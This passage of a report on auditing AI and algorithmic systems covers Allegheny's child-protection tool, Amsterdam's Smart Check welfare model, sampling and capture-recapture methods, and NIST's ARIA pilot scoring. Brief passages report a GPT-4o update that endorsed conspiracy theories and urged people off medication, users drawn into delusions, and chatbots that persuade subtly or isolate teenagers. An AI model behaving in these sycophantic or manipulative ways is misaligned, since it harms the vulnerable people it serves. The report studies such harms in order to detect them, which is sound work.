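The gap shrank by nearly the same amount, but the tool went from more accurate than the workers to less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better. They were also cautious because an investigation can change the outcome that the tool is meant to predict, and because the workers did not agree that this outcome was the right one to judge.

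Rittenhouse (2026) later used the tool's introduction in Allegheny County to estimate its effect on decisions, and found that it reduced the gap between Black and white children in both screening and removals from home. An analysis of errors suggested that children in both groups were better off. These results are more favourable than the before-and-after rates above, which barely changed. Simple rates can hide an effect if the mix of reports changes at the same time, but the two studies may also have covered different reports.

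*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on child protection, supports the same conclusion. When workers could see an algorithm's risk score, the racial gap in investigations narrowed among children with low scores. The score may have prompted workers to compare a low-risk Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. The researchers suggest testing whether this also happens in places where the families, or the workers' beliefs and training, are different.

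*Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) cites the Allegheny research as a case where an audit of outputs overstated racial bias. It recommends that auditors choose one application of a system and observe or interview the people who use it there. It also cites a study in which judges rarely consulted a tool for predicting reoffending, so an audit of the tool's scores revealed little about sentencing.

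That is good advice, but context does not always reduce the harm. Doctors using the health-care algorithm left its racial gap almost unchanged, and workers elsewhere might follow a tool more readily when it confirms a prejudice. The Allegheny interviews were also with workers, not the families they investigated. A smaller racial gap does not show that the investigations were justified or that the families found them fair.

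### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the person's home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

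The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first review. It wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with serious errors. The model gave each application a score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. It did not use gender or nationality. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could have learned the caseworkers' mistakes.

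In late 2021 the developers presented the project's purpose, data and early bias analysis to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on welfare. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. It had three reasons, according to the research site openresearch.amsterdam. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud. It thought the use of personal data was out of proportion to the few irregularities the city would find. It also objected to the city running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

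The developers removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination. In May 2022 they ran the model on recent applications, and investigators checked those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, compares four ways of measuring how the original model treated people with and without Dutch nationality.

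| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flagged people whom it flags wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
| Share of the whole group that it flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate whom it flags | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |

The city chose the third measure after considering how needless investigations affect people, because it wanted each group to bear the same share of that burden. This is a sensible way to connect a statistic to a harm, but the measure does not distinguish a phone call about a missing form from an unannounced home visit.

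By this measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

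To correct the model, the developers changed how much weight past applications had in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. When they tested the new model, the gap in wrongful flags by nationality had almost disappeared.

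The correction widened other gaps, including the one for full-time parents, who were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged. The city had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis, so the journalists found this only later. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal results by nationality might hide unfair treatment of smaller groups, such as migrant women.

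In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and accounts of the results conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations than before and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It also found that the bias had reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch nationals more likely than others. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

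The published evidence does not show which account of performance is right. Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the two could not be compared directly. According to the joint investigation, however, a person reviewed the same applications. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists depended on the city to run their tests and send back totals. When the city repeated parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

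The two accounts are easier to reconcile on bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged. If the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still appear by chance in about 15% of such pilots. The result could therefore reflect a real reversal or chance, so "inconclusive" is a fair description. It was also poor evidence that the model was fair, which the city needed to establish.

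The project's manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. His team wanted to test it for about another year. In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project, and later that month the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped it. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

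The Participation Council's comments and the bias tests both pointed to a risk of discrimination, but the council also wrote that profiling everyone who applied was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A bias test could not settle this objection, which would apply even if the model made mistakes at the same rate in every group. The city never resolved it with the council, which stopped taking part after six months.

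The tests in turn provided information that the council could not. They showed which groups the model's mistakes affected and revealed a different pattern of bias among the caseworkers. Council member Anke van der Vliet said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. It had not asked the city to keep that process as it was, and she and other advocates wanted officials to address the rising cost of living, the paperwork and the distrust that recipients face.

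The statistical evidence had more influence than the council's advice. The advice changed some of the model's inputs, but the alderman stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination, which it had tried to do with statistical tests. The city then returned to the caseworkers' process, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. By June 2025, the city had postponed a promised report on that bias several times.

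The public record is also out of date. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, lists the model as out of use but does not explain why the city abandoned it. The English version, last changed in September 2025, still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff. Those claims date from before the pilot.

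### How far these cases can be generalised

Researchers and journalists tend to write about surprising results, so audits in which both kinds of evidence agreed are probably less well known than these three cases. All three also required unusual access. Obermeyer and colleagues had a hospital's records, Allegheny County supplied and corrected its data, and Amsterdam answered a public records request immediately. Lighthouse Reports had spent more than a year trying to get similar material elsewhere. Rotterdam told Lighthouse's journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Systems whose owners refuse access may have worse problems than these three.

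The cases also don't show which method is better at finding harm, because different people gathered the two kinds of evidence at different times, with different budgets and access. Only the Amsterdam evidence included the views of people who represented those affected, and none of the three studies documented what happened to a particular person because of a wrong score.

A controlled comparison would avoid some of these problems, but few exist, and the Queer in AI workshop did not include one. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues came closer in *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026). They invited 21 people to three workshops in Glasgow to examine two programs that rank search results from Wikipedia. The older program, BM25, mainly matches keywords, while the newer one, MonoT5, uses a neural network to rank results by meaning.

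The researchers also scored both programs with standard measures. One runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant pages appear near the top of the results. For the search "famous doctor", BM25 scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored 1. An auditor who relied on that measure would have preferred MonoT5 and might not have investigated further.

The participants raised concerns that a relevance score does not cover, including how rankings affect what people come to believe, how groups are represented, and the later effects on society. They wanted to see the collection of pages and the logic of the ranking, and they wanted a way to challenge the results. But they did not notice that the researchers had deliberately manipulated one of the rankings. MonoT5's results had seemed so competent that the participants trusted them and examined them less critically.

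Technical auditors might have caught the manipulation. Earlier researchers had found that inserting keywords into a page can inflate its MonoT5 score, so a specialist could test for this directly. The workshops therefore provide some evidence that each approach can find problems the other misses.

The evidence is limited because most participants were students or university staff, and one researcher judged which pages were relevant. Rezk and colleagues also used the relevance scores to confirm that the two programs behaved differently, not as a full expert audit to compare with the workshops. A stronger experiment would plant several known faults in one system and give separate teams of experts and affected people the same time and access. The researchers could then record how many planted faults each team found, how many false alarms it raised, and which other real problems it reported.

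## How can the two methods be joined in one audit?

An auditor who plans both methods as one audit can use the harms to decide what to measure, and the measurements to decide whom to ask next. The work has five steps:

1. Carry out a harm assessment, and use it to choose which uses, groups and failures to measure.
2. Define each failure, and decide what rate would be unacceptable, before seeing any results.
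3. Estimate how often each failure occurs, with a margin of error.
4. Take results that the logs cannot explain to the people affected, and ask for their interpretation.
5. Turn each new incident into a test, and start again when the system or its uses change.

The second step is easy to skip. Bogen recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range before they run a test. A company that already knows its failure rate is 0.6% may convince itself that it had always intended to set the limit at 1%.

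### How harm assessment and testing depend on each other

In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues describe a similar procedure, based on four years of assessing systems for clients. They first list possible harms as broadly as they can, using research, news reports and conversations with users, developers and support staff. They rank the harms only afterwards, so that nobody drops one early because it sounds unlikely. To rank them, they multiply the size of each harm by its likelihood, then do the same for the closest alternative without AI. For example, even if a self-driving car hit fewer pedestrians than a human driver, its collisions would still count as significant if its vision system made them more likely to involve people of colour.

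The assessor uses the ranking to choose tests. When a tool ranks job applicants, false negatives shut out good candidates, while false positives are a serious concern in medicine or engineering, where an unqualified recruit could hurt someone. An assessor who knows the job and how recruiters use the tool can decide which error matters more. The assessor may also suspect that the tool treats a school's name or a hobby as a stand-in for race or class, and can look for CVs that vary in those details. Small vendors often lack enough real CVs labelled with applicants' race and sex, so Hasan and colleagues advise them to pick a few likely failures and write artificial CVs to test for them.

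The test results then change the risk assessment. If swapping the school's name barely moves an applicant's rank, the assessor can treat that risk as smaller and examine other risks. Hasan and colleagues let the risk assessment alter the test plan, but once the client agrees to the changes, they don't change the plan again until testing ends, which preserves some independence.

Confidentiality agreements prevented the publication of real cases, so readers cannot check how often a risk assessment changed a test, or whether the change uncovered anything. The health-care algorithm that predicted costs provides independent support for the case for joining the two methods, because testing those predictions alone would not have revealed the harm.

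### Matching each measure to an interest

*The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021) proposes a "relevancy matrix" to connect the two kinds of finding. Each row is an interest someone has at stake, such as a student's privacy. Each column is a *metric*, a feature of the system that an auditor can score, such as its accuracy or its bias against a social group. In each cell, the auditor rates how much the interest could suffer if the system did badly on that metric.

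Their example is software that grades essays. Bias against a social group is highly relevant to a student's interest in equal treatment but has little to do with privacy. Openness about how the software collects and uses data is highly relevant to privacy. They rate it moderately relevant to equal treatment, because the vendor might use students' essays to update the software and so make an existing bias worse.

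The auditor rates how relevant each metric is to each interest, scores the metrics separately, and then looks for poor scores on metrics that are highly relevant to some interest. Different teams can do the rating and the scoring. Keeping the two steps separate makes it easier to notice when an audit has counted one problem twice, and lets auditors reuse the relevance ratings for another product in the same setting.

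For the company in the four-use example, part of the matrix might look like this.

| Interest at stake | Correct court deadlines | Equal accuracy across languages | People know that AI is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debtor's home | High | High | Medium |
| An applicant's fair chance of a job | Low | High | High |
| A shopper's refund | Low | Medium | Low |
| The safety of a debtor whose violent partner reads her messages | Low | Low | Low |

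The last row has no high rating, so the company could score perfectly on all three metrics without protecting this woman. A report that listed only the metrics would not show this gap. The auditor needs another measure for her, such as whether the assistant warns users before it saves a chat.

The ratings are still judgments, and Brown and colleagues want a written reason for each one. They describe the framework as a sketch that needs further development. They also warn against treating everyone in a category alike, so "debtors" may need several rows.

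### Sampling where the harm is

After choosing the failures, the auditor has to decide which conversations to read. In the earlier example, reading a stratified sample of 250 conversations from each use, instead of 1,000 at random, raised the expected number of harmful failures from 0.84 to about 8.8. The stratified sample also gives a somewhat more precise estimate of the overall rate. Its standard error is:

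SE = √(sum over uses of W² × p(1 − p) / n)

Here W is a use's share of all conversations, p is its failure rate, and n is the number of its conversations in the sample.

| Use | W | p | Expected failures among 250 | Share of the squared standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 90% | 0.01% | 0.025 | 73% |
| Debt advice | 6% | 0.5% | 1.25 | 16% |
| Health questions | 3.5% | 1% | 2.5 | 11% |
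| Screening job applicants | 0.5% | 2% | 5 | 0.4% |

The standard error is about 0.067 percentage points, compared with 0.092 for the simple random sample. Both are large relative to a true rate of 0.084%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from customer service, because each failure there represents so many conversations.

An auditor who wanted only the overall rate should therefore read more customer service conversations. The most precise division of 1,000 conversations would be about 517 from customer service, 243 from debt advice, 200 from health and 40 from screening. This would cut the standard error to 0.055 points, but the auditor would expect to see only about four failures, and fewer than one in screening, so the design would be poor for finding out what happens to job applicants.

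The harm assessment can also narrow the search within a use. In the earlier example, 3,000 of the 60,000 monthly debt conversations concern a court claim, and the assistant gives the wrong deadline in 2% of those. A random sample of 250 debt conversations would include only 12 or 13 about court claims, and the auditor would have a 78% chance of seeing no wrong deadline. If all 250 concerned court claims, the auditor would see five wrong deadlines on average, with less than a 1% chance of seeing none. Hasan and colleagues likewise require bias tests to have enough data on the ethically important cases to give statistically significant results.

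The auditor could find these conversations by searching the logs for terms such as "claim form". This search would miss people who write only about "a letter I'm scared to open", so the auditor should also read a smaller sample of the other 57,000 conversations.

Complaints can suggest which groups to sample separately. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows when a group's over-representation among complaints is evidence that it suffers more harm. For instance, people who write in a second language might make up 20% of the debt service's users but 35% of its complainants, which is 1.75 times their share of users. They may just complain more readily. If the auditor can justify assuming that they make at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harm as the average user, their risk of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. The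 complaints cannot confirm the figure of 1.25, so the auditor needs other evidence for it, such as interviews.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They replayed the reports in order and checked 29 groups defined by age and sex, correcting for the number of groups and for repeated checking. Three versions of the test, at three thresholds, all flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. The earliest alarm would have come on 22 February 2021 and the latest on 20 April. But the researchers chose myocarditis with hindsight, and officials at the time would first have had to suspect it.

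### Estimating the harm that nobody reported

The auditor can check the sampled failure rate against lists of people who reported harm. Suppose that, for one month's debt conversations, the company's complaint log lists 40 people and a charity's files list 30, six of whom also complained to the company. Together the lists cover 64 different people. If a fifth of all harmed people complained to the company, as the charity's clients did, the 40 complaints imply a total of 200 harmed people.

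The usual formula gives the number of cases that both lists missed:

missing cases = b × c / a

The formula bc/a estimates how many cases are on neither list, where a is the number on both lists and b and c are the numbers on only one. With a = 6, b = 34 and c = 24, the estimate is 34 × 24 / 6 = 136. Adding the 64 known cases gives an estimated total of 200. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used this formula to estimate unrecorded deaths from official and church records.

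The assumed failure rate of 0.5% implies 300 harmful failures a month, 50% more than the 200 estimated from the two lists. Chance alone could explain the difference, since an approximate 95% interval for the estimate runs from about 120 to 400. If four people had been on both lists instead of six, the estimate would have been 40 × 30 / 4, or 300.

There are also reasons to expect overlapping lists to give too low a total. The formula assumes that people on one list are no more likely than others to be on the second. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which compares Norwegian records of deaths at work, quotes a warning that researchers cannot test this assumption directly. If people on one list are more likely to be on the other, the overlap is too large and the estimated total too small. According to *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders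 using multiple systems data*, this commonly happens because people who have enrolled once for help are more likely to enrol again, and because some people are more likely than others to appear on any list.

Unequal chances of appearing on the two lists could explain the whole gap between 200 and 300. Suppose the assistant harmed 300 people, 100 of whom never connected their loss with the chat. If each of the other 200 had a 20% chance of complaining to the company and an independent 15% chance of going to the charity, there would be on average 40 complaints, 30 charity cases and six people on both lists, as in the example. The estimate of 200 would then be correct for the people who knew what had happened to them, but it would leave out the 100 who did not.

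Referrals have a similar effect. If two of the six people complained only because the charity's advisers told them to, their complaints provide no independent evidence about the total. Without those two complaints, the log has 38 cases and the overlap is four, so the estimate rises to 38 × 30 / 4 = 285.

Some errors push the estimate up instead. If a charity solves a client's problem, the client may have no reason to complain, which makes the overlap too small. Failing to match two records of the same person has the same effect. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* compared a news-based list with official records but could not match 95 of the list's 1,086 deaths. It had to assume that officials had classified those deaths in the same way as the rest. Matching will be harder for an auditor who has only a nickname in one file and an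 email address in the other.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists, so that researchers can assess how the lists depend on each other. A law centre's files could be the third list here. But three lists may still not give a reliable total. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, used three to estimate how many people in England used opiates or crack cocaine. The lists covered 192,551 users who were in treatment, had been arrested for possession or were on probation. Four statistical models fitted the lists perfectly and gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model selects the one with the highest total, which experts considered infeasible. Adding a list of prisoners raised the estimate to 1.6 million.

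Jones and colleagues recommend building the model from knowledge of how the lists are related. For the debt service, the auditor should ask the charity's advisers how often they send clients to the company's complaints page, because the auditor can't learn this from the counts alone. If someone has verified the 64 cases, the auditor can report them as a minimum and give 200 as a rough estimate that is more likely to be too low than too high. Similarly, Mengesha and colleagues argue that public incident databases probably give a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, even if they overcount some incidents, because so much harm goes unreported.

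### Taking results back to people and turning incidents into tests

Auditors can't always explain the patterns they find in the logs. For example, they might find that people with limited English get the right court deadline as often as everyone else but leave the conversation after one answer twice as often. These users may have learned what they needed or given up.

The auditor could show a few of these conversations, with personal details removed, to people with limited English at a law centre. They might explain that they paste the answer into a translation app, which garbles the name of the court form. The auditor could then translate other answers and check whether the instructions are still correct. Because the problem would still be only a hypothesis, this test should use conversations that played no part in suggesting it. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which communities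 identified culturally specific harms that standard evaluations had missed. Cha describes a tool called WeAudit, which lets members of a community examine a system together and send developers reports they can act on.

Incidents should also lead to new tests. When an adviser confirms that the assistant gave a wrong deadline, the auditor can save the conversation, have the adviser write a correct answer, and add variants in which the person mentions two letters or writes in another language. The company should rerun these tests after every update. It should not see all the variants, because engineers might correct only the answers to those exact wordings and leave the underlying fault in place. The auditor must also keep these results out of the estimate of how often the assistant fails, because the tests are based on known failures.

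In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent channel for such reports. People would report bad experiences with a particular system, and an administrator would combine the reports over time. The administrator would act when the reports formed a worrying pattern, since one bad experience does not necessarily mean that the system has a fault.

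Dai and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users posted online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think the quick response was partly luck, because the problem affected all kinds of users and made for funny or shocking posts. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of using ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues found no comparable public response from OpenAI. This second problem was probably harder to fix, but they suspect that individual stories also put less pressure on a company than visible evidence of a widespread fault.

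### When the findings conflict

Sometimes the harm assessment and the statistics disagree. Neither should win automatically, because each can be wrong in ways that an auditor can check.

| Conflict | Possible explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Documented harm, no measured effect | The sample was too small or missed the relevant situation | Calculate the highest failure rate the result allows, then sample that situation |
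| | Testers used a new account or different settings | Replay the person's conversation with its history and instructions |
| | The measure misses the harm | Ask an adviser to judge the answers without the scoring rule |
| | The company has since changed the system | Compare dates, and test the old version if it still exists |
| | Something else caused the loss | Check letters and court records, and compare similar people who did not use the assistant |
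| Measured effect, no complaints | People cannot see the failure | Contact some of those affected and trace what happened to them |
| | People find it hard or risky to complain | Try the complaints process, and ask charities and law centres |
| | The harm builds up slowly | Interview users again after several months |
| | Someone corrects the error in time | Watch how staff use the answers |
| | The model judge raised false alarms | Have people check the conversations it flagged |
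| Opposite directions | The groups ask different kinds of question | Compare failure rates within each kind |
| | The evidence covers different people, dates or versions | Repeat both analyses for the same people and period |
| | One method counts cases and the other reflects severity | Report the number and severity separately |
| | The labels are less accurate for one group | Have people relabel a sample from each group without knowing which is which |

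When a case file documents harm but the tests find none, the auditor should first check whether the tests could have detected it. If 250 random debt conversations contain no harmful failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the 3/n rule, or 720 failures a month. A larger sample won't help if the tests leave out the conditions in which the failure occurs. For example, a test from a new account would miss a failure that depends on what a user said last week.

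Hasan and colleagues offer another explanation for such conflicts. Users may distrust or misunderstand a system that works properly. In that case, the remedy is clear communication instead of a better algorithm. They report that misunderstandings often caused the harms they saw. But this explanation is convenient for the client paying for the assessment, so the assessor should accept it only after ruling out that the statistical test was too weak to detect a real fault.

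A lack of complaints is weak evidence that an AI system is harmless when the people it harms are unlikely to complain. Jiao and colleagues note that growing dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional difficulties rarely produce a single event that someone can report. None of the 1,331 incidents they studied included a child's own account. If an auditor finds that a chatbot discourages teenagers from seeing their friends, a lack of complaints from teenagers should not count against the finding.

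Findings that seem to conflict can both be right. In this invented example, interviews suggest that people with limited English get worse answers about debt, yet in the logs the assistant makes fewer mistakes with them overall.

| Wrong answers | Fluent English | Limited English |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 5 of 500 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Questions about court claims | 30 of 500 (6%) | 9 of 100 (9%) |
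| All questions | 35 of 1,000 (3.5%) | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) |

People with limited English get worse answers to both kinds of question. Their overall error rate is lower only because they ask fewer of the hard ones. The table doesn't show why so few of them ask about court claims, so that is a question for the next round of interviews. They may receive fewer claims, or they may have stopped trusting the assistant with them.

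While the auditor investigates, the company can make cheap, reversible changes, such as adding a line about the acknowledgment form to every answer about court claims. An expensive or irreversible change, such as closing the service, needs stronger evidence unless the possible harm is very serious.

### Who can do which part

The audit described so far assumes that one auditor has access to everything, but in practice the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a charity uses it for debt advice. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) ask what fairness requires when a model's uses are unknown. They divide the work between *providers*, who make a model available to others, and deployers.

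They do not think a provider can make a model fair for every use in advance. For example, researchers have used AI to find old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home. A model "de-biased" so that it never produced racist language might be useless for this. They also want providers to study how their training decisions affect later products, and to disclose which deployers use their models and in what fields. Without that information, an outsider who finds discrimination may be unable to tell whether it comes from the model or from a deployer's changes, and each company can blame the other. Disclosure could also reveal whether several employers, landlords and lenders rely on the same model, which might then repeatedly turn down the same person.

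In the preprint, Raman and colleagues add that providers can still report general links between a model's behaviour and people's social groups, because these links suggest where to look for problems. Providers that cannot afford the research should disclose more so that others can do it.

Deployers are closer to the people affected. Raman and colleagues want them to disclose what the system is for, how it personalises its answers and which social groups its users belong to. Data on social groups can endanger people, for instance by exposing their immigration status, so deployers could share it only with auditors and public agencies. The division might look like this for the invented company.

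| Task | Developer of the model | Company running the assistant | Charity or employer using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify uses | List customers and their fields | List clients and the instructions for each | Describe what people do with the answers |
| Assess harm | Describe the model's general hazards | Examine hazards from instructions and saved chats | Interview debtors or applicants and read case files |
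| Estimate frequency | Run benchmarks and compare groups | Sample the logs separately for each use | Check answers against what later happened |
| Repair | Retrain the model and warn customers | Change the instructions and rerun the tests | Find and help the people harmed |

A developer whose customers disclose nothing may still learn something from its own traffic. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe Anthropic's system Clio, which groups similar conversations and uses the company's model Claude to label each group. The developer would learn from a label such as "reviewing CVs" that someone uses the model for hiring, but not what happened to the applicants.

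It also matters who runs the reporting channel. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that the organisation behind a system can investigate and repair it quickly but may ignore what it learns. An outside body sees little beyond the reports and cannot change the system, though it can apply legal or media pressure. A client organisation is in between, like the hospital system in one project they describe, which collected doctors' comments on an AI tool that writes up appointments. Such a client can pass recurring errors to the vendor and tell its own staff when to be careful.

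No single test covers everything. Raman and colleagues list eight kinds of test, which differ in whether they take place before or after release, use natural or artificial data, and involve insiders or outsiders. Incident reports come from outsiders and real use, but they tend to miss pervasive problems, such as a system rarely mentioning a particular group. An audit of past outputs could find this, because nobody has first filtered those outputs for obvious harm.

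Disclosure could expose commercially sensitive customer lists, so Raman and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies could hold them. Heavy reporting duties could burden small companies more than large ones, and governments with weak oversight could use the data for surveillance. Raman and colleagues want regulation to require disclosure because, they say, market incentives alone will not produce enough of it. Their paper is an argument about duties and does not test whether disclosure reduces harm. In the meantime, a developer's licence could require customers to state each use and who could be harmed by a wrong answer.

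## Should the findings be merged into a single score?

An audit of the four-use assistant would produce case files, interview notes and a failure rate for each use, and the company's managers might reasonably ask for one number. A single score can help them choose between systems that are already acceptable, but it is a poor way to decide whether a system is acceptable, because good results in one area can outweigh a grave harm in another. A NIST pilot study illustrates what information a combined score keeps and loses.

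### The ARIA pilot

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe the ARIA 0.1 pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The three scenarios required applications to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around a person's dietary needs, or give accurate travel information. Plot spoilers were a harmless substitute for private or dangerous information. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) say in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that each round of ARIA will have to establish how well such substitutes work.

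NIST tested the applications in three ways. In *model testing*, it gave them fixed prompts, such as a request for Fourth of July hamburgers for someone with coeliac disease. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to recommend a recipe containing an allergen. In *field testing*, people used it for an ordinary task, such as planning a meal. Trained annotators labelled the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

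The field testers were people doing an assigned task, not people with documented harms. Their questionnaire, which NIST (2025) reproduces, asked how likely they were to prepare the recommended meal, but not what happened to anyone who ate it. The pilot therefore combined expert judgments with users' impressions and did not include a harm assessment.

### How the meal planner scored 6.30

The pilot's score is called the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. It runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. In the pilot it covered only validity and reliability, roughly whether an application did what it was meant to do and did so consistently. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain the calculation, using data from 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and the annotators:

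1. Convert every label and questionnaire answer to a number from 0 to 10.
2. Average the answers to each question across conversations.
3. Average the questions, keeping annotators and testers separate.
4. Average the annotators' score and the testers' score within each type of testing.
5. Take the highest of the three results as the overall score.

In field testing, the method also uses medians (middle values) in steps 2 and 3. The published figures are consistent with a median for the testers' questions in step 3 and an ordinary average for the annotators' questions.

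In model testing, the annotators' scores for the meal planner were 9.00 for not operating as claimed, 7.00 for not addressing the query, 5.33 for breaking a guardrail, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for user dissatisfaction. A *guardrail* is a rule about what the application may share and what it must withhold. The average, 6.30, was also the overall model testing score, because the prompts were scripted and there was no human tester to fill in a questionnaire.

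| Type of testing | Annotators | Testers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | None | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest) | | | 6.30 |

A plain average of the three combined scores would be 4.16. Taking the maximum is more cautious, since two good results cannot cancel out a bad one. But the lower scores then have no effect. The field-testing score could have risen from 2.80 to 6.20 without changing the overall 6.30. The overall score also depends entirely on the least certain result if that result is the highest. Greenberg and colleagues note that the meal planner's high scores in model testing came from small samples.

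Less visible choices, such as whether to use a median or a mean, can also change both the overall score and which type of testing looks worst. The television application's overall score of 4.29 came from field testing, where the calculation took the median of the field testers' five item scores. Using the mean would have lowered the field-testing score to 3.46, making red teaming's 3.55 the highest result.

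The travel application scored 2.88. NIST warns that comparisons between the three applications are "not meaningful", because each had a different task. The scores also have no margins of error, and Greenberg and colleagues advise against using them to rank the models. The meal planner's score of 6.30 is therefore not evidence that it was riskier than the other two.

### Disagreements beneath the score

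In field testing, annotators gave the meal planner a worse score than users did (3.56 against 2.03), but users gave the television application a worse score than annotators did (5.00 against 3.58). Users scored the television application 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but 0 for revealing spoilers. Annotators, who had reference material on the series, gave it 3.26 for breaking its guardrail. Some users may have missed a spoiler, or the annotators may have been counting cases in which the application withheld harmless information, which also broke the rules. Averaging the application's two overall scores to 4.29 hides this difference and the need to explain it.

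The larger gap for the meal planner was between types of testing. On the same five questions, annotators' scores averaged 6.30 in model testing but 2.84 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the model may have handled automated, one-off prompts badly, or that the prompts did not resemble real meal planning. Their other suggestion, that users may have missed problems the annotators saw, cannot explain this gap because annotators gave both sets of scores.

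Annotators also disagreed with one another. The design by Schwartz and colleagues called for them to settle differences by consensus in a formal review, and to record any that remained instead of taking a majority vote. According to NIST's counts, the annotators' labels for guardrail violations changed considerably after calibration.

| Did the application break a guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
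|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | Not listed |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | Not listed |

Among the definite answers, the share of violations fell from 29% to 18%. The second set is much smaller, so part of the drop may be due to which labels it includes rather than annotators changing their minds. A reader who saw only a score to two decimal places would not know how uncertain its inputs were.

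### Why people want one score

Without a single score, a manager choosing a meal planner would have to weigh 27 item scores for each candidate. A single score is also easy to track from month to month. And if the company fixes the formula in advance, it can't pick whichever of the 27 figures looks best after each update. Governments use scores for similar reasons. Canada, for example, attaches stricter duties to automated decisions with higher impact scores.

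Schwartz and colleagues hope that people will eventually use CoRIx to follow an application over time and compare it with others. But they designed it as a tree of results, with the overall score at the top and the individual answers at the bottom, so that strengths in one area would not hide weaknesses in another. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, told GovCIO Media & Research (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*) that one number is "often insufficient". Readers can start with the overall score and then look at specific behaviours.

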